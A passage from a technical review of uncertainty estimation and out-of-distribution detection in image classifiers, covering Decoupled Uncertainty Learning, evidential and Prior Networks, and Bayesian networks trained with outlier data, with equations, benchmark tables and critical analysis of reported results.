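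Nandy and colleagues trained evidential networks for comparison, which reached 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% on CIFAR-100, one and two points below ordinary networks. They were much worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than the best methods, though most of those methods had the advantage of seeing outliers during training. Other researchers have questioned whether the learned evidence measures unfamiliarity at all.

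*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) keeps the same aims: high evidence for the correct class, low evidence for the others and high vacuity on unseen kinds of input. In this formulation, the same $K$ outputs determine both the class prediction and the vacuity. The Natural Posterior Network is older but separates them more, because it computes its evidence from a density and its class probabilities from a softmax.

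Even that separation is incomplete. Adding 1 to every parameter ties the mean to the precision, in evidential networks and both kinds of Posterior Network alike. The highest class probability can be at most

$$\max_k \bar\mu_k \leq 1 - u + \frac{u}{K}$$

With two classes and a vacuity of 0.9, no class can have a probability above 55%. These models cannot predict 95% cat with a precision near zero, which is possible when the parameters have the form $e^{f_k(x)}$.

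## Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

The outlier penalties described so far all change the class probabilities that a network gives to outliers. The uniform penalty and the Prior Network flatten them on purpose, and energy fine-tuning tends to flatten them as a side effect. Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, is designed to leave them unchanged. It fine-tunes a trained classifier so that its Dirichlet distribution spreads out on outliers while the mean stays the same. If the classifier gave a picture of a truck a 95% probability of being a cat before fine-tuning, it should still do so afterwards, but with a much wider Dirichlet distribution around that prediction.

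DUL preserves the classifier's wrong answers on outliers to protect its accuracy on noisy images of known classes, such as the noisy cat. Flat predictions on outliers do harm when they carry over to those images. Li and colleagues likewise blame the loss of accuracy on training a model to be uncertain about the label over a large set of inputs. DUL does not train for uncertain labels, so there should be no flatness to carry over. The theorem about the uniform penalty still holds for DUL, but it no longer matters much because a classifier that stays confident on outliers has a high uniform penalty, which makes the theorem's lower bound on its loss under noise low.

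### The objective

For an outlier $\tilde{x}$, let $p_0$ be the class probabilities of the starting classifier and $h_0$ the differential entropy of its Dirichlet. Let $p$ and $h$ be the same quantities during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues first write the aim as a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log F_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\|\max(0,\; h_0 + m_{\text{out}} - h)\|_\tau\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(p) = H(p_0) \text{ for every outlier}$$

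The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images. The second is a hinge penalty, which falls to zero once the differential entropy is at least $m_{\text{out}}$ above its old value. $\tau$ sets the type of norm. The constraint keeps the total uncertainty of each prediction at its old level.

Nobody can enforce a separate constraint for each of a million outliers while training a deep network, so the final objective replaces the constraint with a penalty:

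$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log F_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\lambda\,\|\max(0,\; h_0 + m_{\text{out}} - h)\|_\tau + \gamma\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\Big]$$

The weight $\gamma$ is unrelated to the detection threshold of the same name. The penalty is softer than the constraint because it raises the loss instead of forbidding changes, but it also applies to changes that the constraint allows. For example, a network that changed its prediction for the truck from 95% cat to 95% dog would satisfy the constraint, since both predictions have the same entropy, but it would incur a KL penalty of 2.65 nats.

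The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. Suppose the old classifier gave an outlier a 99.1% probability for one of ten classes and 0.1% for each of the others. If the new prediction is uniform, the divergence is 3.9 nats with the new prediction first, as in DUL, and 2.2 nats in the opposite order. DUL's order therefore penalizes a uniform prediction more heavily when the old classifier was confident about an outlier.

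The procedure is short:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data in the ordinary way, and keep its original weights for reference.
2. Draw a batch of labelled images and a batch of outliers.
3. For each outlier, compute $p_0$ and $h_0$ with the original weights and $p$ and $h$ with the current ones.
4. Take a gradient step on the sum of the three terms, and return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10, this runs for 20 epochs with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 2$. At test time, the label comes from the class probabilities and the detection score is the differential entropy.

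For example, if an outlier in a three-class problem has Dirichlet parameters (80, 10, 10), its predicted probability for the first class is 80% and its differential entropy is −4.2. Changing the parameters to (8, 1, 1) raises the entropy to −2.6 without adding any KL divergence, because the mean stays the same. Changing them to (1, 1, 1), the flat Dirichlet that the Prior Network uses as its target, would raise the entropy to −0.7 but add 0.51 nats of divergence. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, this second change would increase the divergence penalty by 1.02 and the entropy reward by at most 0.57, so DUL's objective would be worse at (1, 1, 1) than at (8, 1, 1).

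### Accuracy kept, some detection given up

Zhang and colleagues used the same networks, outlier sets and Gaussian noise as in their tests of the older penalties. The table compares DUL with the ordinary classifier and, in each setting, the competing method with the lowest FPR95. One of these competitors, POEM (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022), trains from scratch and repeatedly selects the outliers closest to the familiar data.

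| Familiar data and outliers | Noisy accuracy, ordinary | Noisy accuracy, DUL | FPR95, DUL | Best competing FPR95 | Noisy accuracy of that competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 87.35% | 88.01% | 5.89% | 3.32% (POEM) | 78.89% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 87.35% | 87.93% | 6.87% | 7.58% (WOODS) | 83.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 55.95% | 56.27% | 12.49% | 9.89% (POEM) | 42.18% |
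| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 55.95% | 56.19% | 23.32% | 24.99% (Prior Network) | 47.67% |
| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | 74.84% | 75.59% | 49.14% | 51.62% (largest logit, no fine-tuning) | 74.84% |

DUL preserved the ordinary classifier's accuracy under noise in all five settings. Its small gains on CIFAR are within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that DUL improves accuracy. On clean data, its accuracy stayed within half a point of the ordinary classifier's.

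DUL's detection results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, it had the fourth-lowest FPR95 of the seven methods trained on outliers, behind POEM, energy fine-tuning (3.61%) and the Prior Network (4.28%). It accepts about 59 of every 1,000 novel-class images, compared with POEM's 33, but correctly labels about 880 of every 1,000 noisy images, compared with POEM's 789. Most users would probably accept this trade-off, but it is at odds with the conclusion in Zhang and colleagues' slides that a method can be optimal for both aims "without trade-off".

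This trade-off is also better than the one a weaker penalty gives. In the experiment that varied the weights of the older penalties, the energy penalty kept accuracy almost unchanged only at an FPR95 of about 14%.

With TIN-597 as outliers, DUL had the lowest FPR95 on both CIFAR datasets. POEM's was far higher, at 24.3% on CIFAR-10. A variant of DUL that selects outliers the way POEM does gave no consistent benefit. It lowered FPR95 slightly on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 6.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597.

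The ImageNet-200 result is the least impressive for detection. DUL had the lowest average FPR95 there, but it still accepted almost half of the novel images and improved by only 2.5 points on a score that needs no fine-tuning. Separating the two uncertainties does little for novel classes that resemble known ones. The FPR95 was 30.8% on textures and 33.2% on photographs of plants and animals, but 59.9% on NINCO, a set chosen to share no classes with ImageNet, and 72.4% on SSB-hard, which holds 49,000 images of 980 classes from the larger ImageNet collection.

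The CIFAR averages also hide a difference between the two LSUN test sets. One contains small crops from the original pictures, and the other contains whole pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC, DUL accepted 44.7% of the crops as familiar but none of the shrunken pictures. ImageNet-RC also consists of shrunken pictures, so the network may have learned to recognise traces of shrinking or the look of a whole scene at low resolution. Either would help much less with outliers from another source. With TIN-597, the gap was much smaller, and DUL accepted 7.1% of the crops and 3.8% of the shrunken pictures.

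### Other kinds of corruption

Gaussian noise is only one way to damage a picture. Across the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C, the average error was 23.71% for DUL with ImageNet-RC and 23.64% for the ordinary classifier. With TIN-597 it was 24.08%. On the CIFAR-100 version of the test, the averages were 47.73% and 48.01% for DUL and 48.03% for the ordinary classifier. (One summary table in the appendix lists these CIFAR-100 errors as CIFAR-10 results, which can confuse a reader who compares the two.)

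The results for individual corruptions are more informative, because a few corruptions accounted for much of the error that the older penalties added. Under glass blur, the error was 82% for the uniform penalty with ImageNet-RC, 42.8% for DUL and 42.4% for the original network. On JPEG-compressed images, it was 51.3% for energy fine-tuning with TIN-597, 18.7% for DUL with the same outliers and 18.6% for the original network. If TIN-597 does carry compression artefacts, DUL may still learn to associate them with outliers, but this no longer harms classification. DUL's largest increase in error on any corruption was 1.3 points, under glass blur with TIN-597 as outliers.

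On corrupted ImageNet-200 images, DUL had an average error of 56.9%, one point below the ordinary classifier. Most of the other outlier methods also did slightly better than the ordinary classifier, averaging between 57.0% and 57.2%, so this test hardly distinguishes DUL from them.

### Which part of the method protects accuracy

DUL combines two ideas, a detection score based on the Dirichlet and a penalty for changing old predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested the second by adding the KL term to the older methods, on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC:

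| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Energy penalty with KL term | 95.19% | 87.45% | 6.17% |
| Uniform penalty | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Uniform penalty with KL term | 96.10% | 87.41% | 29.56% |
| DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

The energy hybrid performs almost as well as DUL. It recovers the accuracy lost under noise and reaches nearly the same FPR95 without using differential entropy. This is less surprising given that raising the energy lowers the precision, and the KL term makes the network do this without moving the mean. The energy hybrid is therefore a decoupled method too. Its one clear disadvantage is that it loses almost a point of clean accuracy.

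This cannot fix the uniform penalty, because the penalty pushes the prediction on an outlier toward uniform while the KL term pulls it toward the old prediction. Zhang and colleagues explain this conflict correctly but say that it prevents a substantial improvement in accuracy. In their results, however, accuracy under noise rises by almost 15 points, while detection gets much worse, with the FPR95 going from 6.6% to 29.6%.

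These comparisons suggest that classification is protected mainly by the KL term, and that the Dirichlet score matters because training for detection can still change it when the prediction is held fixed.

DUL fine-tunes on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.00005, while the plain uniform and energy penalties use 0.001, which is 20 times higher. Smaller steps keep a network closer to its starting point whatever the loss, so part of the preserved accuracy may come from the lower learning rate. The paper does not include a comparison at equal learning rates, which would show how much.

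Some evidence suggests that the KL term matters apart from this. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty on texture images with and without the term, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Total, data and distributional uncertainty all rose without it. With it, distributional uncertainty still rose, but data uncertainty fell and total uncertainty stayed about the same.

On CIFAR-10, DUL takes about as long to train as other fine-tuning methods. An epoch with ImageNet-RC took 330 seconds on one consumer graphics card, compared with 355 for the energy penalty. On CIFAR-100, DUL took 926 seconds and the energy penalty took 356, though the timings of several methods vary between datasets for no obvious reason. DUL also needs a set of outliers, which Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation but consider minor.

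### What happens to data uncertainty

Total uncertainty is the sum of data uncertainty and mutual information, so if training keeps the total fixed and raises mutual information, data uncertainty must fall by the same amount. Differential entropy is not part of that sum, but lowering the precision while keeping the mean fixed reduces data uncertainty regardless of how the spread is measured.

Data uncertainty is supposed to describe ambiguity in the picture itself, and the picture has not changed. Zhang and colleagues say that the fall in data uncertainty meets their expectations, and it does no harm for their purpose because neither the label nor the detection score uses it. But it could mislead anyone who uses data uncertainty for something else. For instance, a hospital that sends ambiguous scans to a second reader could not take a low value from a DUL-trained network to mean that a scan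 is clear.

The arithmetic also limits how much detection can gain. Mutual information cannot exceed the total uncertainty that the KL term holds in place, and differential entropy has a similar limit. Let $p$ now stand for the largest mean class probability. The other $K-1$ probabilities are non-negative and have means that add up to $1-p$. A non-negative quantity with mean $m$ has a differential entropy of at most $1 + \ln m$, and the joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate ones, so

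$$h \leq (K-1)\left[1 + \ln\frac{1-p}{K-1}\right]$$

When the prediction is the mean of the Dirichlet, the classifier's confidence limits the differential entropy $h$. With ten classes, $h$ can reach at most −31.5 for an outlier held at 90% confidence and −17.0 for one held at 50%. The outliers that a classifier misjudges most confidently therefore have the least room for $h$ to rise.

### A margin out of reach

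For ten classes, the flat Dirichlet has the highest possible differential entropy, $-\ln 9!$, or about −12.8. The margin $m_{\text{out}}$ is 30 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so an outlier's entropy would have to start below −42.8 to reach the target. The published averages for clean CIFAR-10 images are around −21, and outliers should normally start higher than familiar images, so the network can probably never satisfy the hinge.

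Training still works, but with $\tau = 1$ and the target always out of reach, the hinge term never switches off and its gradient is that of $-\lambda h$. This gradient doesn't depend on the margin or the recorded value $h_0$, so tuning the margin around 30 would have no effect. Every outlier receives the same pressure towards a wider Dirichlet, however wide it already is, and only the KL term and the cross-entropy on labelled images oppose it. In practice, the balance between $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ determines how far the detection score moves.

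For CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC, Zhang and colleagues instead set $h_0$ to zero and use −370 as a fixed target, with $\tau = 2$. The maximum differential entropy for 100 classes is $-\ln 99!$, about −359, so this target is attainable and the hinge can fall to zero. For ImageNet-200, they use the precision to measure distributional uncertainty, for numerical stability. The CIFAR settings also list a second margin, for familiar images, but the published objective has no term that uses it. By analogy with the energy penalty, it may belong to an extra hinge that keeps familiar images at low differential entropy. The good results in the table therefore come from at least three versions of the detection term.

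### Confidence and precision tied together again

In the ImageNet experiments, the Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k = \exp(\max(0, f_k(x)))$. The function sets negative logits to zero before taking exponentials, so every parameter is at least 1. The Prior Network in the same comparison uses $\alpha_k = \max(0, f_k(x)) + 1$, which has the same minimum.

That minimum, which evidential networks share, restores part of the tie between confidence and precision that DUL is meant to cut. If the top class has mean probability $p$, the other $K-1$ parameters add up to $(1-p)\,\alpha_0$ and to at least $K-1$, so

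$$\alpha_0 \geq \frac{K-1}{1-p}$$

| Top probability | Minimum precision, 10 classes | Minimum precision, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 398 |
| 95% | 180 | 3,980 |
| 99% | 900 | 19,900 |

Suppose a 200-class network gives an image of a truck a 95% probability of being a cat, and the KL term keeps that prediction fixed. The truck's precision must then be at least 3,980. An unclear image of a real cat, with a top probability of 50%, can have a precision of only 398, so a detector that uses precision would flag the cat before the truck. Parameters of the plain form $e^{f_k(x)}$ do not impose this minimum.

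Zhang and colleagues also state that "$\alpha_0$ is set to 12" for DUL on CIFAR, but they do not explain the number's role. If it were a fixed precision, with parameters of at least 1, it would limit the top probability on CIFAR-10 to 25% and keep the differential entropy above −13.8, far from the reported −21. It would be impossible on CIFAR-100, where the precision is at least 100. The number may be left over from the Prior Network, whose loss needs a hand-set precision for familiar images.

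Their uncertainty measurements suggest how the method avoids the floor in practice. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a DUL network had an average total uncertainty of 0.03 nats and differential entropy of −21.2. These figures cannot describe the same distribution, because entropy is at least $1-p$. The average of $1-p$ is therefore at most 0.03, and the bound on $h$ then puts the average differential entropy below −42.

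The most likely explanation is that the class probabilities come from an ordinary softmax over the logits, while the differential entropy comes from a Dirichlet whose parameters cannot fall below 1. A Dirichlet with one parameter of 20 and nine of 1 has a differential entropy of −21.3, which fits the reported value, but its mean gives the top class a probability of only 69%. A softmax over the same logits could easily give more than 99%.

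If this is right, the two uncertainties can diverge. If a network gives one class a logit of 0 and the other nine a logit of −5, the softmax assigns the first class 94%, but all ten Dirichlet parameters equal 1, so the Dirichlet is as flat as possible. Negative logits affect only the softmax, so the minimum precision no longer constrains the label.

But this weakens the theoretical justification, because Zhang and colleagues define the prediction as the mean of the Dirichlet, which in this example is 10% for every class. The differential entropy would still be a usable detection score, computed from the same logits as the label. But it would no longer measure how uncertain the network is about the class probabilities it outputs, which was the reason for calling it distributional uncertainty.

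### Noisy images of known classes

Under the assumption that one image can have high distributional and low total uncertainty, a noisy cat could end up on either side of the detector's threshold. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing variance to CIFAR-10 images and recorded both measures, with ImageNet-RC as outliers:

| Noise variance | Differential entropy, DUL | Differential entropy, comparison | Total uncertainty, DUL | Total uncertainty, comparison |
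|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21.23 | −21.33 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −19.42 | −18.94 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 4 | −16.96 | −15.62 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| 6 | −15.47 | −13.71 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| 8 | −14.85 | −12.91 | 0.98 | 2.20 |
| 10 | −14.58 | −12.85 | 1.14 | 2.28 |

The comparison network lacks the DUL regularisation. Its values change when TIN-597 replaces ImageNet-RC, so it must also have been trained on outliers and is not the unmodified classifier. Under the heaviest noise, its total uncertainty is close to the ten-class maximum of 2.30 nats, which means its predictions are almost uniform. DUL keeps total uncertainty at half that level, which is consistent with its better accuracy.

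The second column, which shows DUL's detection score, differential entropy, is less reassuring. On pictures of known classes, the score rises steadily with the noise. At a variance of 4, close to the 5 used in the main experiments, the average is halfway from its clean value to the ceiling of −12.8. At a variance of 10, it is almost four fifths of the way. With TIN-597 as outliers, the rise is smaller, from −21.48 to −15.78. Zhang and colleagues present high distributional uncertainty on noisy images as a success, because total uncertainty stays comparatively low. But it also means that the detector can flag a noisy picture of a cat as unfamiliar even when the classifier labels it correctly.

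It is unknown how often the detector rejects noisy images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The FPR95 calculation includes no noisy images, and accuracy under noise counts all of them, even those the detector would have rejected. A system with 88% accuracy under noise and an FPR95 of 6% might therefore reject a large share of the noisy images it would have labelled correctly. Reporting how many noisy images pass the detector, and the classifier's accuracy on those, would show how often this happens.

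The rise also occurs outside DUL. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) measured distributional uncertainty in three ways in an evidential network and found that all three grew similarly as corruption increased, while disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. Heavily corrupted images are unlike the training data, so a score that responds to unfamiliarity should respond to them, but this does not settle whether a detector should flag them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* places covariate shifts on a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed point at which a model should stop answering. DUL has no way to set that point because its training contains no noisy images of known classes.

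### Replication and related work

Li and colleagues confirmed the problem that DUL addresses, but nobody appears to have published a replication of DUL or a method that builds directly on its objective. All the results for DUL come from Zhang and colleagues, who averaged five runs on CIFAR and three on ImageNet-200.

The closest related work concerns only the detection score. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses differential entropy to find unfamiliar objects in road scenes, where the network has to classify every pixel. On the Fishyscapes-Static benchmark, its method had a false positive rate of 13.2%, compared with 15.8% for an energy score and 25.2% for Monte Carlo dropout on the same network design. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 56.3%, compared with 36.6% for the energy score. Differential entropy can therefore be a good detection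 score outside the classification of small images. These results are not evidence for DUL's other claim, that its training preserves accuracy under noise.

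## Bayesian networks over weights and the use of outlier data

Decoupled Uncertainty Learning uses outliers to train a network to measure unfamiliarity. A Bayesian neural network may provide such a measure without this training, through the disagreement between networks drawn from its posterior over weights. If it is trained on cats and dogs, these networks should agree about cats and dogs but disagree about a truck. Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee this disagreement, though, and Bayesian networks detect novel inputs much better when they also learn from outliers. To learn from them, a Bayesian network needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable an outlier is under given weights.

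### Why the posterior can be narrow on novel inputs

The posterior combines a prior over weights with the labels of the training images, and neither describes which images are common. Together with the network's architecture, the prior over weights acts as a prior over functions, which controls how much a label on one image constrains the prediction for another. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that this function prior determines whether uncertainty is high away from the training data.

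Their simplest case is a prior that allows only two classifiers, which differ on every input. Suppose one gives "cat" a probability of 95% wherever the other gives it 5%. If both start out equally probable, three labelled photographs that fit the first classifier make it 6,859 times as probable as the second. The prediction for a truck then comes almost entirely from the first classifier, so the disagreement between the two adds almost no uncertainty, even though no training image looked like a truck.

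Real networks can represent far more functions, so D'Angelo and Henning turned to a case where they could compute the posterior exactly. With a suitable prior, an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a kernel $k(x, x')$. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one training example at $x_1$, with noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the function at $x$ is

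$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1) + s^2}$$

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, depends only on the distance between inputs. With a single training point and $s^2 = 0.01$, the variance is 0.01 at that point, 0.64 at a distance of $\ell$ and almost 1 at $3\ell$. With many training points, the subtracted term resembles an estimate of the data density, so high variance does indicate unfamiliar inputs.

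The kernel of a ReLU network lacks both properties behind this result. Its prior variance $k(x,x)$ varies with $x$, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between $k(x,x')$ and distance. On two clusters of synthetic points, the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network followed the data much less closely than it did with the RBF kernel. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally intensive method, so poor approximation of the posterior does not explain the mismatch. Replacing ReLU with a cosine function restored the useful behaviour.

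Their evidence from images is weaker. They trained an infinitely wide network to separate pairs of handwritten digits and found a test digit with much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. But they had picked the digit with the highest uncertainty and the piece of clothing with the lowest, and such a pair exists for any imperfect detector.

An earlier benchmark seems to contradict them. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, reported that Bayesian methods detect novel inputs better than ordinary networks, though less well when familiar and novel classes overlap slightly. But only two of the four methods they tested sample weights. The others were a Prior Network, which trains on outliers, and an energy-based model.

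### Useful prior knowledge can hide novelty

The function prior also produces a conflict between prediction and detection. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic curve with an RBF kernel and a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had about half the test error, 0.014 against 0.029, and a clearly higher marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing models. But one full period away from a training point, its variance is as low as at the point itself. This confidence is justified if the curve is periodic, but a detector based on the variance would accept inputs far from any data.

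Similarly, a prior can help a classifier recognize noisy images of cats by extending what the labels imply to images unlike those in the training set. This harms detection only if the prior also extends those implications to images of trucks. Some methods let a designer choose the function's properties directly, but the designer must first list the inputs where those properties should hold. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this resembles training on outliers.

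### Four likelihoods for an outlier

Kristiadi and colleagues, in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that Bayesian networks lagged behind other detectors mainly because they had not been trained on outliers. The researchers compared four ways of labelling outliers, since outliers have no labels of their own.

The first adds a "none" class. The network gets an extra output $f_{K+1}$ with its own weights, and every outlier has the label $K+1$. The loss for an outlier is then

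$$-\log F_{K+1}(\tilde{x}) = \log\big(1 + e^{-E(\tilde{x}) - f_{K+1}(\tilde{x})}\big)$$

where $E$ is the energy of the $K$ ordinary logits.

The second option, soft labels, uses the Dirichlet likelihood with a fixed precision $\gamma$ and treats every label as a set of class probabilities. For an outlier, labelled $1/K$ for each class, this gives

$$\log p = \ln\Gamma(\gamma) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln\Gamma\big(\gamma F_k(\tilde{x})\big) - (\gamma - K)\ln K$$

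Because $\ln\Gamma$ is convex, the expression is largest when all the $F_k$ are equal. The Dirichlet density involves the logarithm of the label, which is undefined for familiar images because their labels contain zeros. The third option, mixed labels, therefore keeps ordinary cross-entropy for familiar images and uses the Dirichlet only for outliers.

The fourth option adds each outlier to the data $K$ times, once with each possible label. The outlier's log-likelihood is then $\sum_k \log F_k(\tilde{x})$, which is the uniform penalty of Hendrycks and colleagues multiplied by $-K$. This makes the penalty usable in Bayes' theorem, but it requires treating one picture as if it had $K$ contradictory labels.

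The last three options all train the class probabilities towards uniform on outliers. Only the none class adds a separate output for detection. Suppose the truck has logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for none. Raising the none logit to 8 gives the none class a probability of 98%, while cat remains 20 times as probable as dog. Gradient descent will not raise only the none logit, because the loss also lowers the cat and dog logits, the larger one most, as the energy penalty does. The none class therefore allows detection to be separated from classification but does not enforce it.

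The table shows results for a WideResNet-16-4 with a Laplace approximation. The training outliers were downscaled ImageNet images, and FPR95 is an average over six test sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 52.4% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary network, uniform penalty | 94.6% | 22.8% | 76.7% | 54.0% |
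| Laplace, no outliers | 94.8% | 53.6% | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Laplace, none class | 94.0% | 20.1% | 76.2% | 47.4% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 93.6% | 38.5% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 94.8% | 21.8% | 76.5% | 52.5% |
| Laplace, every label | 94.6% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% |

The weight posterior alone did not improve detection. Adding outlier data did, and with the uniform penalty, Bayesian and non-Bayesian networks performed about the same. The Laplace approximation is crude, but a more elaborate sampling method also improved with outliers, with its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 falling from 60.3% without them to 25.0% with a none class. A deep ensemble with a none class did best, at 17.0%.

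Averaging over weights helped more with calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups test images by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With the uniform penalty on CIFAR-100, this error was 15.0% for the ordinary network and 4.4% for the Bayesian one.

The none class was less well calibrated than the other options on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that corruption makes a familiar image more like an outlier, so probability moves from its true class to "none". This need not change the predicted label, because a user can ignore the none output and compare only the known classes. However, calibration results don't measure how often that label would be right.

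### Outliers as images on which labellers disagree

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, model how a dataset is created instead of inventing a label for outliers. In their model, several people label each candidate image, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. Someone who must label a picture of a radio as either a cat or a dog can only choose at random, so the labellers will probably disagree and the image stays out of the dataset.

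If $S$ labellers choose independently with the network's class probabilities $F_k(x)$, the probability that they all choose class $k$ is $F_k(x)^S$. The probability of disagreement is

$$P(\text{undefined} \mid x) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(x)^S$$

The probability that the labellers disagree is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With three labellers and two classes, it is 14% when the prediction is 95% cat and 75% when the prediction is evenly split. Wang and Aitchison use $S = 10$ labellers, which raises these values to 40% and 99.8%. Because the number of labellers would otherwise determine how common outliers are, they add a learned constant $c$ to the log-odds of disagreement. Training then maximises the log-probability of the correct label on familiar images and of "undefined" on outliers. Both terms are log-likelihoods, so adding a prior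 over the weights gives a full Bayesian model.

They compared this model with a Bayesian network trained without outliers and an ordinary network trained with the uniform penalty. All three used the entropy of the final prediction as the detection score:

| Test, AUROC | Bayesian, no outliers | Ordinary, uniform penalty | Bayesian, disagreement likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
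| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 against textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

The gains are large, but the comparison lacks an ordinary network trained with the disagreement likelihood, so it cannot separate the effect of the likelihood from the effect of averaging over weights.

On this account, the uncertainty about an outlier is data uncertainty, because more training data would not help anyone assign a radio to a class such as cat. Malinin and Gales wanted to distinguish the blurred animal from the truck, but the disagreement likelihood treats them alike because labellers would disagree about both. This likelihood has no parameters of its own apart from $c$, so it can only mark an image as an outlier by flattening the image's class probabilities. That makes it a principled version of the uniform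 penalty, and it can cause the same damage on noisy images.

### A separate attachment for outliers

In *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023) object to giving all outliers the same label, because this implies that all of them are equally uncertain. A network trained on MNIST digits may still read many house numbers correctly, but it cannot usefully classify a picture of a frog. Uncertainty should therefore rise gradually as inputs become less like the training data.

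Their network, ABNN, has two kinds of parts. An ordinary classifier, the "expectation module", does the main task. Small Bayesian layers, the "distribution modules", attach to its blocks and add random variation to the features. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Hold the attachments fixed and train the classifier on familiar images.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and fit the attachments' weight distribution $q$ to the posterior for familiar images.
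3. Still holding the classifier fixed, push $q$ away from the posterior for outliers.

The third step uses the uniform label that Shen and colleagues criticise, but it moves the weight distribution away from the posterior that fits uniform labels. This widens the distribution, so repeated passes over an outlier give different answers. The classifier's own weights never receive a gradient from outliers, but uncertainty learning is not fully separate from classification because the final label still depends on features that the attachments have altered.

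Shen and colleagues argue that ABNN remains Bayesian, since steps 2 and 3 together fit a posterior with the likelihood

$$\left(\frac{p(\text{ID} \mid \omega)}{p(\text{outliers} \mid \omega)^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $\omega$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the strength of step 3. They assume that this ratio is a valid likelihood. At their setting of $\alpha = 0.95$ the outer exponent is 20, so each familiar label counts 20 times and each outlier label minus 19 times. The formula breaks down at $\alpha = 1$, yet the network performed just as well there, which suggests that the Bayesian reading does not explain its success.

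The attachment itself seems to matter. With MNIST as familiar data and house numbers as outliers, AUROC was 99.4% for the full method, 97.6% without outliers in training, and 97.0% when the whole network was Bayesian and trained on outliers. Accuracy was 99.5%, 99.4% and 99.3% respectively, so on this easy task the attachment helped detection more than classification.

The support for gradual uncertainty is weaker. Shen and colleagues trained networks on images of cats and dogs, then tested whether the networks' confidence could sort images into three groups: cats and dogs, tigers and wolves, and unrelated objects. ABNN sorted 86.3% correctly and the uniform penalty 84.0%. WOODS reached 98.7%, but classified only 64.7% of its training images correctly.

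In most experiments, every method that needed outliers used images of known classes with added noise. This puts the uniform penalty at a disadvantage, because Hendrycks and colleagues had found that networks memorise such noise. It also trains ABNN to be uncertain about noisy images that a classifier should still label. The tests do not measure accuracy on these images.

### Calibration and low confidence in one objective

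Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis, adds a third aim. Besides classifying familiar images and detecting outliers, the network should be well calibrated on familiar data. The objective has a term for each:

$$\min_q \; \mathcal{F}(q) + \lambda_{\text{cal}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[M(\theta)\big] - \lambda_{\text{out}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[\sum_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log F_k(\tilde{x};\theta)\Big]$$

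The first term, $\mathcal{F}$, is the usual loss for fitting an approximate posterior $q$, cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The last is the uniform penalty again, up to a constant factor. The middle term measures miscalibration on $n$ training images:

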